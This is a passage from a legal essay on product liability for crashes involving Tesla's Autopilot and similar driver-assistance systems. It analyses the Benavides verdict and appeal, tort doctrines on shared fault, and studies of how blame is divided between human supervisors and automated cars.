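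Tesla answered that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that at Level 2 the driver decides where to use the system. The second point agrees with SAE's guidance. It is less convincing because the car already refused to engage Autosteer with a door open or the seatbelt unfastened, so Tesla did not leave every decision about using the system to drivers.

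### What helped Tesla

McGee had admitted fault from the start. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. The two sides agreed that if he had done his part as a Level 2 driver, he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Neither side disputed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it.

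The plaintiffs' experts made concessions too. Moore never concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. He accepted that people without Autopilot also look at their phones, that some of them run this same stop sign, and that confining Autopilot to highways would not have kept McGee from accelerating. Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. She had no scientific study showing that the name Autopilot confused people, though she could cite a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

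There was also no evidence that Tesla's publicity had misled McGee himself. Nobody showed that he had seen the company's commercial saying the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and he did not think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase.

But McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane, avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. This is compatible with his admissions, since a driver can know that he is responsible and still expect the car to catch his mistakes. The agreed point about the last five seconds is also weak evidence against the plaintiffs, whose complaint was about decisions Tesla had made long before. McGee was better placed to affect events in those seconds because Tesla could do so only through software it had already written.

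### Why the case went to a jury

Tesla's main argument for avoiding a trial was that McGee's negligence was the sole proximate cause. Bloom rejected it because in Florida an injury can have several proximate causes, and a defendant's conduct need not be the primary one as long as it contributed substantially. She found enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it too much, and that he would probably have been paying more attention if Tesla had reduced that foreseeable danger. The plaintiffs did not have to prove for certain that he would have ignored his phone in an ordinary car.

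Florida law favoured the plaintiffs on the design-defect claim because they could rely on the consumer-expectations test alone, without proposing a safer alternative design. Their claim could therefore survive even though Moore could name no other car that would have braked. Tesla also argued that it had never designed Autopilot to warn or brake in these circumstances. Bloom replied that this was why Moore considered the car defective. Her reasoning means that the maker of any system that defers to a human cannot defend a limit on the system's authority simply by showing that the limit was intentional. The maker must persuade a jury that ordinary users would have expected the limit, or at least that it did not cause the harm.

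The failure-to-warn claim depended on how to define the danger. A manufacturer has no duty to warn people about dangers that are obvious or already known to them, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether this was obvious after Musk had publicly claimed Autopilot was safer than a human driver. She compared McGee to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes his copilot is largely capable of taking over.

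Tesla had given many warnings. The manual said that cruise control might not brake for a stationary object, especially above 50 mph. McGee had not read it, and under Florida law, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate. The claim survived because Cummings testified that the manual, which drivers had to open on the car's touchscreen, was hard to access, and a jury could blame Tesla for that. Bloom considered the messages that appeared when a driver turned on Autosteer closer to instructions than warnings. They told drivers to pay attention but not that they might kill somebody if they didn't.

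Two other claims failed. The plaintiffs lost on manufacturing defect because they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They lost on negligent misrepresentation because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla told them. Bloom also excluded Moore's opinions that Tesla had trained owners inadequately and that releasing "beta" software was itself a defect, because Moore had not explained the basis for either.

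Finally, Bloom let the plaintiffs ask for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. To win them against a carmaker in Florida, plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Four months earlier, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to let another plaintiff seek them over Autopilot, finding that the features were "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Bloom distinguished that case because it was at an earlier stage and had less evidence in the record. The plaintiffs before her had evidence that the NTSB had alerted Tesla to the danger, that other carmakers had limited where their systems worked, and that Tesla could have done the same.

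### The verdict

The trial opened in Miami on 14 July 2025. McGee testified that he "trusted the technology too much" and had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Joel Smith, Tesla's lead lawyer, told the jury that Tesla instructs drivers to keep their eyes on the road, and that McGee had chosen not to and had also been speeding.

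In August the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and assigned most of the blame to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Insurance Journal gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These amounts are only Tesla's share, and dividing them by 0.33 gives the full losses.

| | Benavides' estate | Angulo | Both |
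|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensatory loss | $59.1 million | $70.0 million | $129.1 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | | $242.6 million |

Some reports, such as Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, put the verdict at $329 million, which includes the $86.5 million of compensatory damages that the jury did not assign to Tesla. The usual figure of $243 million is what Tesla would have to pay.

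Comparative fault reduced only the compensatory damages. Punitive damages are for the defendant's own misconduct, so the jury had no reason to reduce them for McGee's share of the blame, and Tesla, though one-third responsible, owed nearly three-quarters of the total damages. The plaintiffs' lawyers revealed afterward that they had been willing to settle for $60 million, Condon reports. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was well below that, so it would have paid less by refusing to settle if the jury had not awarded punitive damages.

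### The appeal and the verdict's force as precedent

At the end of August 2025, Tesla filed a 71-page motion (Electrek, 2026) asking Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Musk and suggesting that Tesla had hidden or lost crash data. It maintained that its failure to produce the data earlier was a mistake. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

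Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region (No. 26-10858). According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the company's opening brief disputes that the car was defective for lacking geofencing to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there is no sign of a ruling as of early December 2026.

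The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. To keep the finding, the plaintiffs need to show only that a reasonable jury could have reached it, and the strikeout log alone provides much of that support. The punitive award has to meet a much higher standard of proof, and *Banner*, a Florida appellate decision on the same technology, weighs against it. The award is also 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, though only about 1.5 times the total.

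The verdict has little value as precedent, because it decides only what Tesla owes these plaintiffs and no other court has to follow it. Jurors do not publish reasons, so nobody can tell whether they cared most about the brakes not engaging, the strikeouts or Musk's promises. Another jury could hear similar evidence and clear Tesla, as one did in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Marquette University Law School, the driver in that crash had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander, who had not chosen to use Autopilot.

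Bloom's orders carry somewhat more weight because they contain legal reasoning that other judges can adopt, but they do not bind those judges either. A published decision by the Eleventh Circuit would bind the federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. But the case is about Florida's product liability law, and the Florida Supreme Court has final authority over what that law means.

The verdict may still influence what companies are willing to pay to avoid a trial. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled such cases faster since *Benavides*. But it attributes this settlement to a ruling in May 2025, before the Florida trial, when the California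 judge allowed claims about Musk's statements and the name "Autopilot" to go forward. Tesla had also been settling Autopilot cases before trial for years, so it is hard to know how much the Florida verdict changed.

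## The view that the supervising person is responsible

The jury in *Benavides* put two-thirds of the fault on George McGee, and Tesla believes he bore all of it. The company compared the crash to "so many unfortunate accidents since cellphones were invented" in a statement Fortune (2025) printed as the trial opened. Many people share the underlying intuition that someone who agrees to watch a machine and then doesn't should answer for what happens.

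Several facts in Dana's case support this intuition. She chose to turn the system on when she could have driven home herself. The manual and traffic law both required her to watch the road, even while the car was steering. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded in *Benavides* that both sides accepted that the driver of a Level 2 car must still obey every traffic law. Dana could no more pass that duty to her car than to a passenger who offered to hold the wheel. She was also the only person who could have stopped the car in the final seconds.

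Supporters of this view also worry that if Dana can share the bill with a carmaker, looking away will cost her less and some drivers will do it more. But comparative fault does not excuse her. If a jury assigns the maker a third of the blame, she is still responsible for the rest, a prosecutor can still charge her, and the crash may injure her too. Making her pay the maker's third as well would probably add little deterrence, especially when an insurer pays. It might deter conduct that people plan, such as Rafaela Vasquez's streaming a television show throughout her trip in Tempe, but it seems very unlikely to stop anyone from feeling around for dropped glasses.

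### Last clear chance

The idea that blame belongs to whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm is old. In the early nineteenth century, an injured person whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident usually could not recover damages. English judges softened this rule in *Davies v. Mann* (1842). A man had left his donkey on the highway with its front feet tied together, and a wagon coming downhill too fast ran it over. The owner won despite his carelessness, because the wagon driver could still have avoided the animal by taking ordinary care. American courts developed this into the rule of last clear chance, which let a careless plaintiff recover in full if the defendant had a later, clear opportunity to prevent the harm and failed to take it.

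Courts mainly used the rule between an injured person and the person he was suing. They did not generally use it to excuse one wrongdoer because another had made a later mistake, even when, as with a maker and a supervisor, the mistakes were months or years apart. The man loading the van could have sued both Dana and the maker, and her later chance to prevent the harm would not have released the maker.

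If Dana had been hurt and had sued the maker, the rule might even have helped her. Under the Restatement's version, a plaintiff who was in danger only because she wasn't looking could recover if the defendant knew of her situation and had reason to realise she was inattentive. Dana's car had detected the van, which she hadn't noticed. A court might well refuse to treat a software detection as the maker's knowledge, since no employee knew about the van, but the maker could not have won simply by pointing out that its own mistake came before hers.

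Florida's Supreme Court abolished last clear chance in 1973, when it adopted comparative fault, and California's did the same two years later. Because a jury can now divide fault by percentage, it doesn't need a rule that puts the whole loss on one side. The agreed fact that McGee was better placed than Tesla in the last five seconds is now only a reason to give him a larger share of the fault.

A statistic often cited in this debate also reflects only the final failure. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a non-profit law firm that promotes free enterprise, told the appeals court in *Benavides* that human error is "the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes". It took the figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The survey behind the figure recorded the last event in the chain leading to each crash, and NHTSA's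 own researchers cautioned against reading that event as the cause or as a finding of fault.

### Superseding cause

Superseding cause is still available as a defense, and it is more useful to a maker because it can release an earlier wrongdoer completely. A court first asks whether the maker's defect was a factual cause of the harm, then whether someone else's later act contributed. Most later acts release nobody, and the injured person can sue everyone involved. A later act releases the maker only if it was so far outside what the maker should have guarded against that holding the maker liable would be unfair. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that McGee's reliance on Autopilot would have to be "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" to count as a superseding cause.

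Drivers look away every day, so Dana's doing so did not break the chain of causation. Under the Restatement of Torts, if a defendant was careless because someone was likely to act in a certain way, that act does not release the defendant from liability. A company that sells a pool gate with a weak latch, for example, cannot defend itself by pointing out that a child pushed the gate open. If ordinary inattention broke the chain, nobody could win a claim that a design depended too heavily on attention, because such claims arise only when somebody was inattentive.

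In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued more persuasively that McGee had been reckless rather than merely inattentive. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, on a road he drove every week, towards a stop sign where he had braked dozens of times. The company cited *DZE v. Vickers*, in which a Florida appeals court refused to hold a drug's maker liable after a driver misused the drug and crashed. It also cited *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft*, in which a federal appeals court attributed a plane accident to the pilot's carelessness, including a poor pre-flight check, rather than the plane's design. The Washington Legal Foundation added *Meador v. Apple*, in which the plaintiffs failed to make Apple pay for a crash they blamed on the distraction of a phone.

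The phone case is a weak comparison because a phone does not take over the steering, and nobody buys one to protect against their own inattention. *DZE* is closer. Someone who misuses a drug before driving does so on purpose, and McGee also sped, made a call, and had repeatedly got around Autopilot's lockout on purpose. But the lockouts that make his conduct look deliberate also made it predictable, and the more of them a maker has in its log, the harder it is for the maker to call the misuse extraordinary.

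The defence would be stronger if the maker had seriously tried to prevent the conduct. For example, a driver who hung a weight on the wheel to fool the sensor and then climbed into the back seat might well break the chain of causation.

### Features that were not customary in 2019

A maker can also argue that it never had a duty to include the missing feature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Tort Reform Association, the online trade group NetChoice and an insurers' association make this argument in a joint brief from July 2026. Florida law judges a design by the technology and knowledge available when the company made the product. The groups argue that in 2019 ordinary buyers did not expect a car to refuse certain roads, monitor the driver with a camera or brake for something outside its lane, and that none of these features was customary. They fear that jurors will forget how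 recently a familiar feature was new. The three-point seat belt, for example, dates from 1959, and by 1968 federal law required seat belts in every new car.

Custom is good evidence of what buyers expected, but it can't settle what a reasonable company would have done, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt precautions. Judge Learned Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios had missed storm warnings and lost their barges, and he held the tugs' owners liable although the industry had no general custom of fitting radios. In *Benavides*, two of the three features were also on sale by 2019. General Motors' Super Cruise did not operate on unsuitable roads, and it used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Tesla objected that the plaintiffs' experts had named no comparable car with all three features, but a plaintiff who alleges three separate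 defects does not need to find one car that avoids them all.

The Chamber's argument about the braking is stronger. The plaintiffs could not name a 2019 car that would have stopped for the Tahoe, and designing one to do so might have caused more false alarms. Tesla said its car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for developing future features but has no connection to the brakes or steering. If so, the detection does not prove that the car McGee bought could have braked safely.

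The plaintiffs could lose the whole verdict because of this weakness. Nobody knows which defect the jury accepted, and Tesla argues that Eleventh Circuit precedent requires a new trial if any theory put to the jury is unsupported by the evidence. Judge Bloom rejected that argument, but the Eleventh Circuit will decide the question independently.

### Obvious dangers

On warnings, the Chamber relies on the rule that nobody has to warn of obvious dangers. A Florida appeals court applied the rule against a plaintiff who had stood on a nine-foot-high machine that was not a work platform. The Chamber argues that if Tesla's car had lacked Autopilot, nobody would have expected a warning against speeding through a stop sign without watching the road. That is true, but Bloom was concerned about reliance on Autopilot, a danger that doesn't exist in a car without it. The Chamber's better argument is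 that people who see too many lawyerly warnings start to ignore all of them.

The plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claim has a more serious problem. It relied on the touchscreen manual being hard to open, but McGee testified that he had never read the paper manuals for his other cars either, so a paper manual would probably have made no difference.

Tesla also counts one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before impact. According to Bloom's pretrial order, McGee received only one new alert in the last 66 seconds, a visual one when Autopilot shut itself off just before the crash. If both accounts are right, the other alerts came more than a minute before he hit the Tahoe, possibly before he dropped the phone.

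### Whether liability discourages safety technology

The Chamber calls this kind of liability an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing and a driver-facing camera, but not that every car does, so Tesla could have reduced its exposure to liability by leaving out driver assistance. In the Chamber's view, the law should not make a car with some safety features riskier to sell than a car with none.

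Suppose a feature prevents 100 serious crashes a year but causes 10 others by encouraging drivers to relax, so there are 90 fewer overall. If the maker must pay part of the damages for the 10, its only return for preventing the 100 is what buyers will pay for a safer car, and they may not pay much for the safety of pedestrians. If damages are large and unpredictable, the maker may drop the feature. But liability also gives it a reason to keep the feature and prevent the 10 crashes, perhaps by adding a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

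The comparison with a car that has no safety features is also more convincing for some features than for others. Emergency braking takes no part of the job away from the driver, so it would be perverse to punish a maker for fitting a limited version instead of none. Autosteer takes over part of the driving, which creates a new danger that the driver will stop watching. Similarly, in tort law, a stranger on a beach generally has no duty to rescue a swimmer, but someone who begins a rescue and leads others to hold back must carry it out with reasonable care.

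There is little evidence that liability has held back driver assistance. The Washington Legal Foundation cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who concluded that liability often keeps new products that would reduce accidents off the market. It also cites a 1989 article in *Science* whose lead author ran the chemical company Monsanto. Neither the Foundation nor the Chamber names a carmaker that withdrew or delayed a driver-assistance feature for fear of being sued. The Chamber would leave reasonable design choices to engineers and regulators, but Tesla never answered the NTSB's recommendation to restrict where such systems work.

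Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also makes the innovation argument in his brief. Electrek reports that he asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to remove or reduce the punitive damages. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

### Punitive damages

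The Washington Legal Foundation's brief covers only the $200 million in punitive damages. The Foundation argues that a court should not allow them if the maker met industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risk, or if a third party was mainly to blame, and that all three conditions hold for Tesla. It also warns that jurors in a strict-liability case may punish a company for a defect alone.

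Compliance and efforts to improve safety are relevant evidence, because Florida requires something close to manslaughter for punitive damages. The driver's larger share of the blame is less relevant, because a company can be grossly reckless while causing less than half of the harm. Bloom says that *Banner*, the other Florida Autopilot case, was at an earlier stage, but the Foundation has a useful reply. The plaintiff in *Banner* asked for punitive damages only after both sides had finished gathering evidence.

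Tesla's supporters have a stronger case on the amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. Bloom applied that cap to the full $129 million loss, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber, the Foundation and Uthmeier would multiply only Tesla's share. Otherwise, the Chamber notes, a defendant who was 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court seems to agree. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), it measured a tobacco company's punitive damages against the $150,000 the company owed after the reduction for fault, not the jury's full $300,000 award. The Chamber and the Foundation also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the compensatory sum when that sum is large.

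| If the court | Punitive damages | Total Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the award alone | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Applies Florida's cap to Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limits the award to Tesla's compensatory share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Removes punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |

### Verdicts and prosecutions

Before *Benavides*, juries had sided with Tesla. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on. Jurors told Reuters that they blamed driver distraction and that Tesla had clearly warned drivers the car did not drive itself. But Hsu was suing over her own injuries and, unlike the bystanders in *Benavides*, had taken on the job of watching the road.

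That October, a jury in Riverside County cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered the car off the road, Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on, and the jury found no manufacturing defect. Although Lee had been drinking, this verdict is weaker support for the view because the jurors did not have to decide whether a working system had relied too much on its driver.

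Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes *Benavides* as a sign that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may not persuade juries. One verdict is weak evidence for this, particularly because that jury did assign most of the blame to the driver.

Judges have been reluctant to accept the argument before a trial, even on facts much worse for the driver. *Miller v Averett* (New York Supreme Court, Kings County, 2026) concerns a head-on collision in 2023 that killed everyone in both cars. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Heath Miller, who was driving its Model Y, was solely responsible. It offered evidence that his blood alcohol was 0.25 per cent, more than three times the limit, and that he was going at least 99 mph, too fast for Autopilot to be on. Judge Peter Sweeney denied the whole motion. At that stage he had to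 accept the plaintiff's allegations unless Tesla showed that there was no significant dispute about them, and the plaintiff's expert denied that the speeding car in Tesla's footage was Miller's. Tesla may still win on this argument if it can later prove the facts it alleged.

Prosecutors have had more success against drivers. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first American felony case against a driver over a fatal crash involving a widely sold driver assistance system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation. As with Vasquez, the plea meant that no jury considered how much the system's design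 had contributed, though a criminal jury would not have divided the blame by percentage. The victims' families sued both Tesla and Riad.

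## The view that the maker is responsible for relying on an inattentive person

On the opposing view, Dana's lapse was an ordinary event that the maker of her car should have planned for. Its supporters argue that the maker knows, often from its own data, that some people will stop watching the road when a car steers itself. It could have made a lapse less dangerous with a chime, a camera facing the driver or stronger emergency braking. They conclude that by leaving these out and relying on Dana's attention, the maker sold a car with a defective design.

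The first two steps are hard to dispute in the Tempe and Key Largo cases. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, and Tesla's software had locked George McGee out of Autopilot 23 times. The third step is harder to establish. Every car depends on its driver's attention, and a 1995 hatchback isn't defective just because it can't stop by itself. Except in states such as Florida, the injured man's lawyers would normally have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. In any state, they would have to show that such a design would have helped him.

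The fourth step rests on an established principle in the Restatement's rules on products. A maker that could reasonably have designed a danger out of its product can't just warn people about it, because some won't read the warning and others will forget it. New Jersey's Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), after a punch press crushed a teenage factory worker's hand. The press had no guard, and its maker said that buyers customarily fitted their own. The court held that a jury could still find the maker liable. It also rejected the worker's carelessness as a defence, because a guard is meant to protect careless workers.

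Dana is in a worse position than the worker because she injured somebody else, but the argument doesn't depend on excusing her. A jury can find a design defective and still put most of the fault on the driver, as the jury in *Benavides* did.

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) extends the argument to AI products in general. Engineers choose a system's training data, tests and structure long before anyone uses it, and she thinks a person who joins at the end can't reliably make up for bad choices. She suggests that we would expect better design if we knew no human could step in. A maker that expected Dana's seat to be empty would hardly have released software that predicts a collision and then does nothing. But requiring a system to be safe without a human would be too strict as a legal test, because no driver assistance system would pass, including those that prevent crashes. Tschider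 also doubts that supervisors can understand an opaque system well enough to challenge it. This is less of a problem in driving, because Dana didn't need to understand the software to see a van.

### What the log adds

A log showing that the car detected the van helps the man's lawyers most on the cost side of the Hand formula. Suppose equipping a car to detect stationary vans costs $400 and adding a chime costs another $3. Suppose also that one car in 100,000 will at some point hit a person in a collision the chime would have prevented, causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is then $50 per car.

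A maker starting from nothing would have to spend $403 to avoid a $50 loss, so leaving out the whole system would not be careless. But Dana's car already had to detect vans to steer and control its speed, so the maker only had to spend the last $3. Even that could be unjustified if false alarms annoyed or endangered drivers enough to outweigh the $47 net benefit.

The log is also evidence of what the company knew, but for this purpose one night's record matters much less than the records of the whole fleet. If thousands of cars have sent back records of drivers ignoring reminders, the company has had time to read them and change the design. It can't defend a negligence claim by saying that nobody read them, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. Punitive damages usually depend on what the company consciously disregarded, so a plaintiff seeking them would want to prove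 that someone at the company had read the records.

### Does detecting a danger create a duty to act?

The maker might accept all of this and still object that noticing a danger doesn't create a duty to do something about it. American law generally imposes no such duty. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a strip-mine operator urged a visitor to jump into a trench full of water, then stood by while the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the operator had no duty to rescue him. By the same reasoning, the maker could say that Dana endangered the man and that its software merely happened to detect him.

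But the rule does not protect people who created the danger themselves. The Pennsylvania court stressed that the visitor was a competent adult who had chosen to jump. The man loading his van had made no such choice, and he was endangered by a moving car. The Restatement treats a driver's failure to brake as bad driving rather than a failure to rescue, because the driver's conduct as a whole put others at risk. The maker's system was holding Dana's car at 60 km/h and steering it towards the van, so the maker can't plausibly claim to be a bystander. If a security camera on a nearby shop had detected the coming collision, its manufacturer would owe the man nothing, because the camera had no part in moving the car.

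The maker's position is better if the person was doing all the driving and the car offered only emergency braking. In that case the danger came from the driver, and the maker looks more like a rescuer whose help was not enough. This is another reason the dispute over McGee's foot on the accelerator matters.

A second exception covers people who take on the job of protecting others and do it carelessly. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railroad had posted a watchman at a crossing although no law required one. He gave no warning until it was too late, and a train hit a truck. A federal appeals court held that a passenger in the truck who knew about the watchman and relied on him could recover damages from the railroad.

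The man loading the van never relied on Dana's car and may not even have seen it. But under the Restatement, an injured outsider can also base a claim on the reliance of the person being helped. If Dana looked away because the maker had led her to believe that the car would stop by itself, the man can use her reliance. It would be difficult to prove how much of the job the maker had taken on. It undertook to steer and control the speed, but in the manual it left the watching to her. To counter the manual, the man's lawyers would need something like Elon Musk's 2016 statement about automatic braking.

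In a design-defect claim, the man may need neither exception, because he would not have to argue that a new duty arose when Dana's car was 50 metres from the van. Havir had a duty to design the press with reasonable care, even though it had no duty to go to the factory and pull the worker's hand out. Similarly, the maker of Dana's car chose months or years before the crash what the software would do after it predicted a collision, and it had a duty to make that choice carefully, given what it knew the car would be able to detect.

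The maker can reply that holding it responsible punishes it for adding sensors. A rival's car with no forward camera would have hit the man too, but there would be no log to show a jury. If logged detections lead to verdicts against makers, companies may fit fewer sensors or keep fewer records.

This worry is weakest for the sensors in Dana's car, because the maker could not have sold a self-steering car without them. Leaving out a sensor is also legally risky, since a plaintiff can argue that its absence was the defect. The worry is much stronger for experimental detection, such as the "shadow mode" in which Tesla said its car had detected the Tahoe. Running software without letting it brake is a good way to learn how often it would brake unnecessarily, and a company would have reason to stop doing so if every such detection proved that the car should have braked.

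Courts have dealt with a similar problem. In federal trials, an injured person generally can't use a repair or redesign made after the accident to prove that the original product was defective, because otherwise companies might hesitate to improve their products. The person can use it to show that a better design was feasible, if the company denies this. A court could similarly treat experimental detections as proof that the car could detect the object, but not that it was ready to act on the detection.

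### The moral crumple zone

Even if the law holds the maker partly responsible, the people who apply the law may overlook the maker's share. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system's reputation by absorbing blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control. This can happen by accident or by design.

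One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the people who had designed the control room or put off repairs.

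Rafaela Vasquez fits this description only in part. She was the only person prosecuted over the Tempe crash and had little control over the system, but she had a good deal of control over whether the car hit Elaine Herzberg.

Psychologists have tested whether people blame the human more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death.

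In one version of the story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. The 786 American participants in the first experiment blamed the second driver, giving a human 87 points and a machine 84. In another version, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When a machine was driving and a human was supervising, as in Dana's case, the human got 73 points and the machine 57, although both had made a mistake.

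A second experiment, with 779 people, added cars with only one driver. The ratings below are for crashes in which nobody steered away from the pedestrian, and they combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Who was driving | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76 | 36 |
| Human, with a machine supervising | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with a human supervising | 70 | 60 |
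| Machine alone | 33 | 76 |

The third row, in which a human supervises a car that drives itself, matters most for the maker. Adding the human supervisor lowered the rating of the car or its maker from 76 to 60, while adding a machine supervisor lowered a human driver's rating only from 76 to 73. This is close to what Elish's theory predicts. A company that puts a person in the seat gets some protection from blame, even if the person does nothing to prevent the crash.

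The size of the effect is much less certain. Awad and Levine (2020) repeated the test with stories that looked like newspaper articles. Among 375 people, the human's rating was nearly 11 points higher than the machine's, but in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans the gap was only 2.6 points. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, puts the total number of participants at almost 5,000, but the main analysis covers 3,932, partly because it leaves out those who judged cars with a single driver. Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased towards absolving carmakers and suggest that federal safety rules may have to compensate. The effect went in the same direction in all five experiments, but a gap of 2.6 points in the best sample is weak evidence for predicting verdicts.

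These experiments also don't establish that people blame the human too much, because that depends on what the human could have done. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that had driven well for a long time and then asked its driver to take over immediately. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, yet they didn't blame the distracted driver any less or shift blame to the manufacturer. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points lower than the driver's.

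Some of this blame is reasonable. A drunk driver also has less ability to avoid a crash, and people don't treat that as an excuse. In some of the stories, the driver had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news. But participants put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered, which is more troubling because people can't easily prevent that.

Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, found a similar pattern among people eligible for jury service. They put most of the fault on the human who received a handoff from a machine, even when that person probably could not have done better. They did so for both a car crash and a racially biased bail decision that a judge had made with an algorithm's help. When one human handed over to another, they divided the fault equally. They assigned more fault to people or machines that seemed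 more capable of moral choice. Explaining to participants how people perform in handoffs partly corrected the bias, which suggests that a plaintiff's lawyer would benefit from calling an expert on the subject.

However, the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, which found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver when a partially automated car crashed. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers however difficult the situation was. Liu's result is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments than the 2021 result, which is compatible with them because it compares cars that drive themselves with cars that people drive, so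 there was no human supervisor to blame.

Jurors learn far more than the readers of a short story. The jury in *Benavides*, which found against Tesla, had heard about the strikeouts and Musk's promises. The moral crumple zone is probably a greater danger where nobody presents evidence about the design, as in early news coverage or a prosecution that ends in a guilty plea.

### Accidents in which nobody was careless

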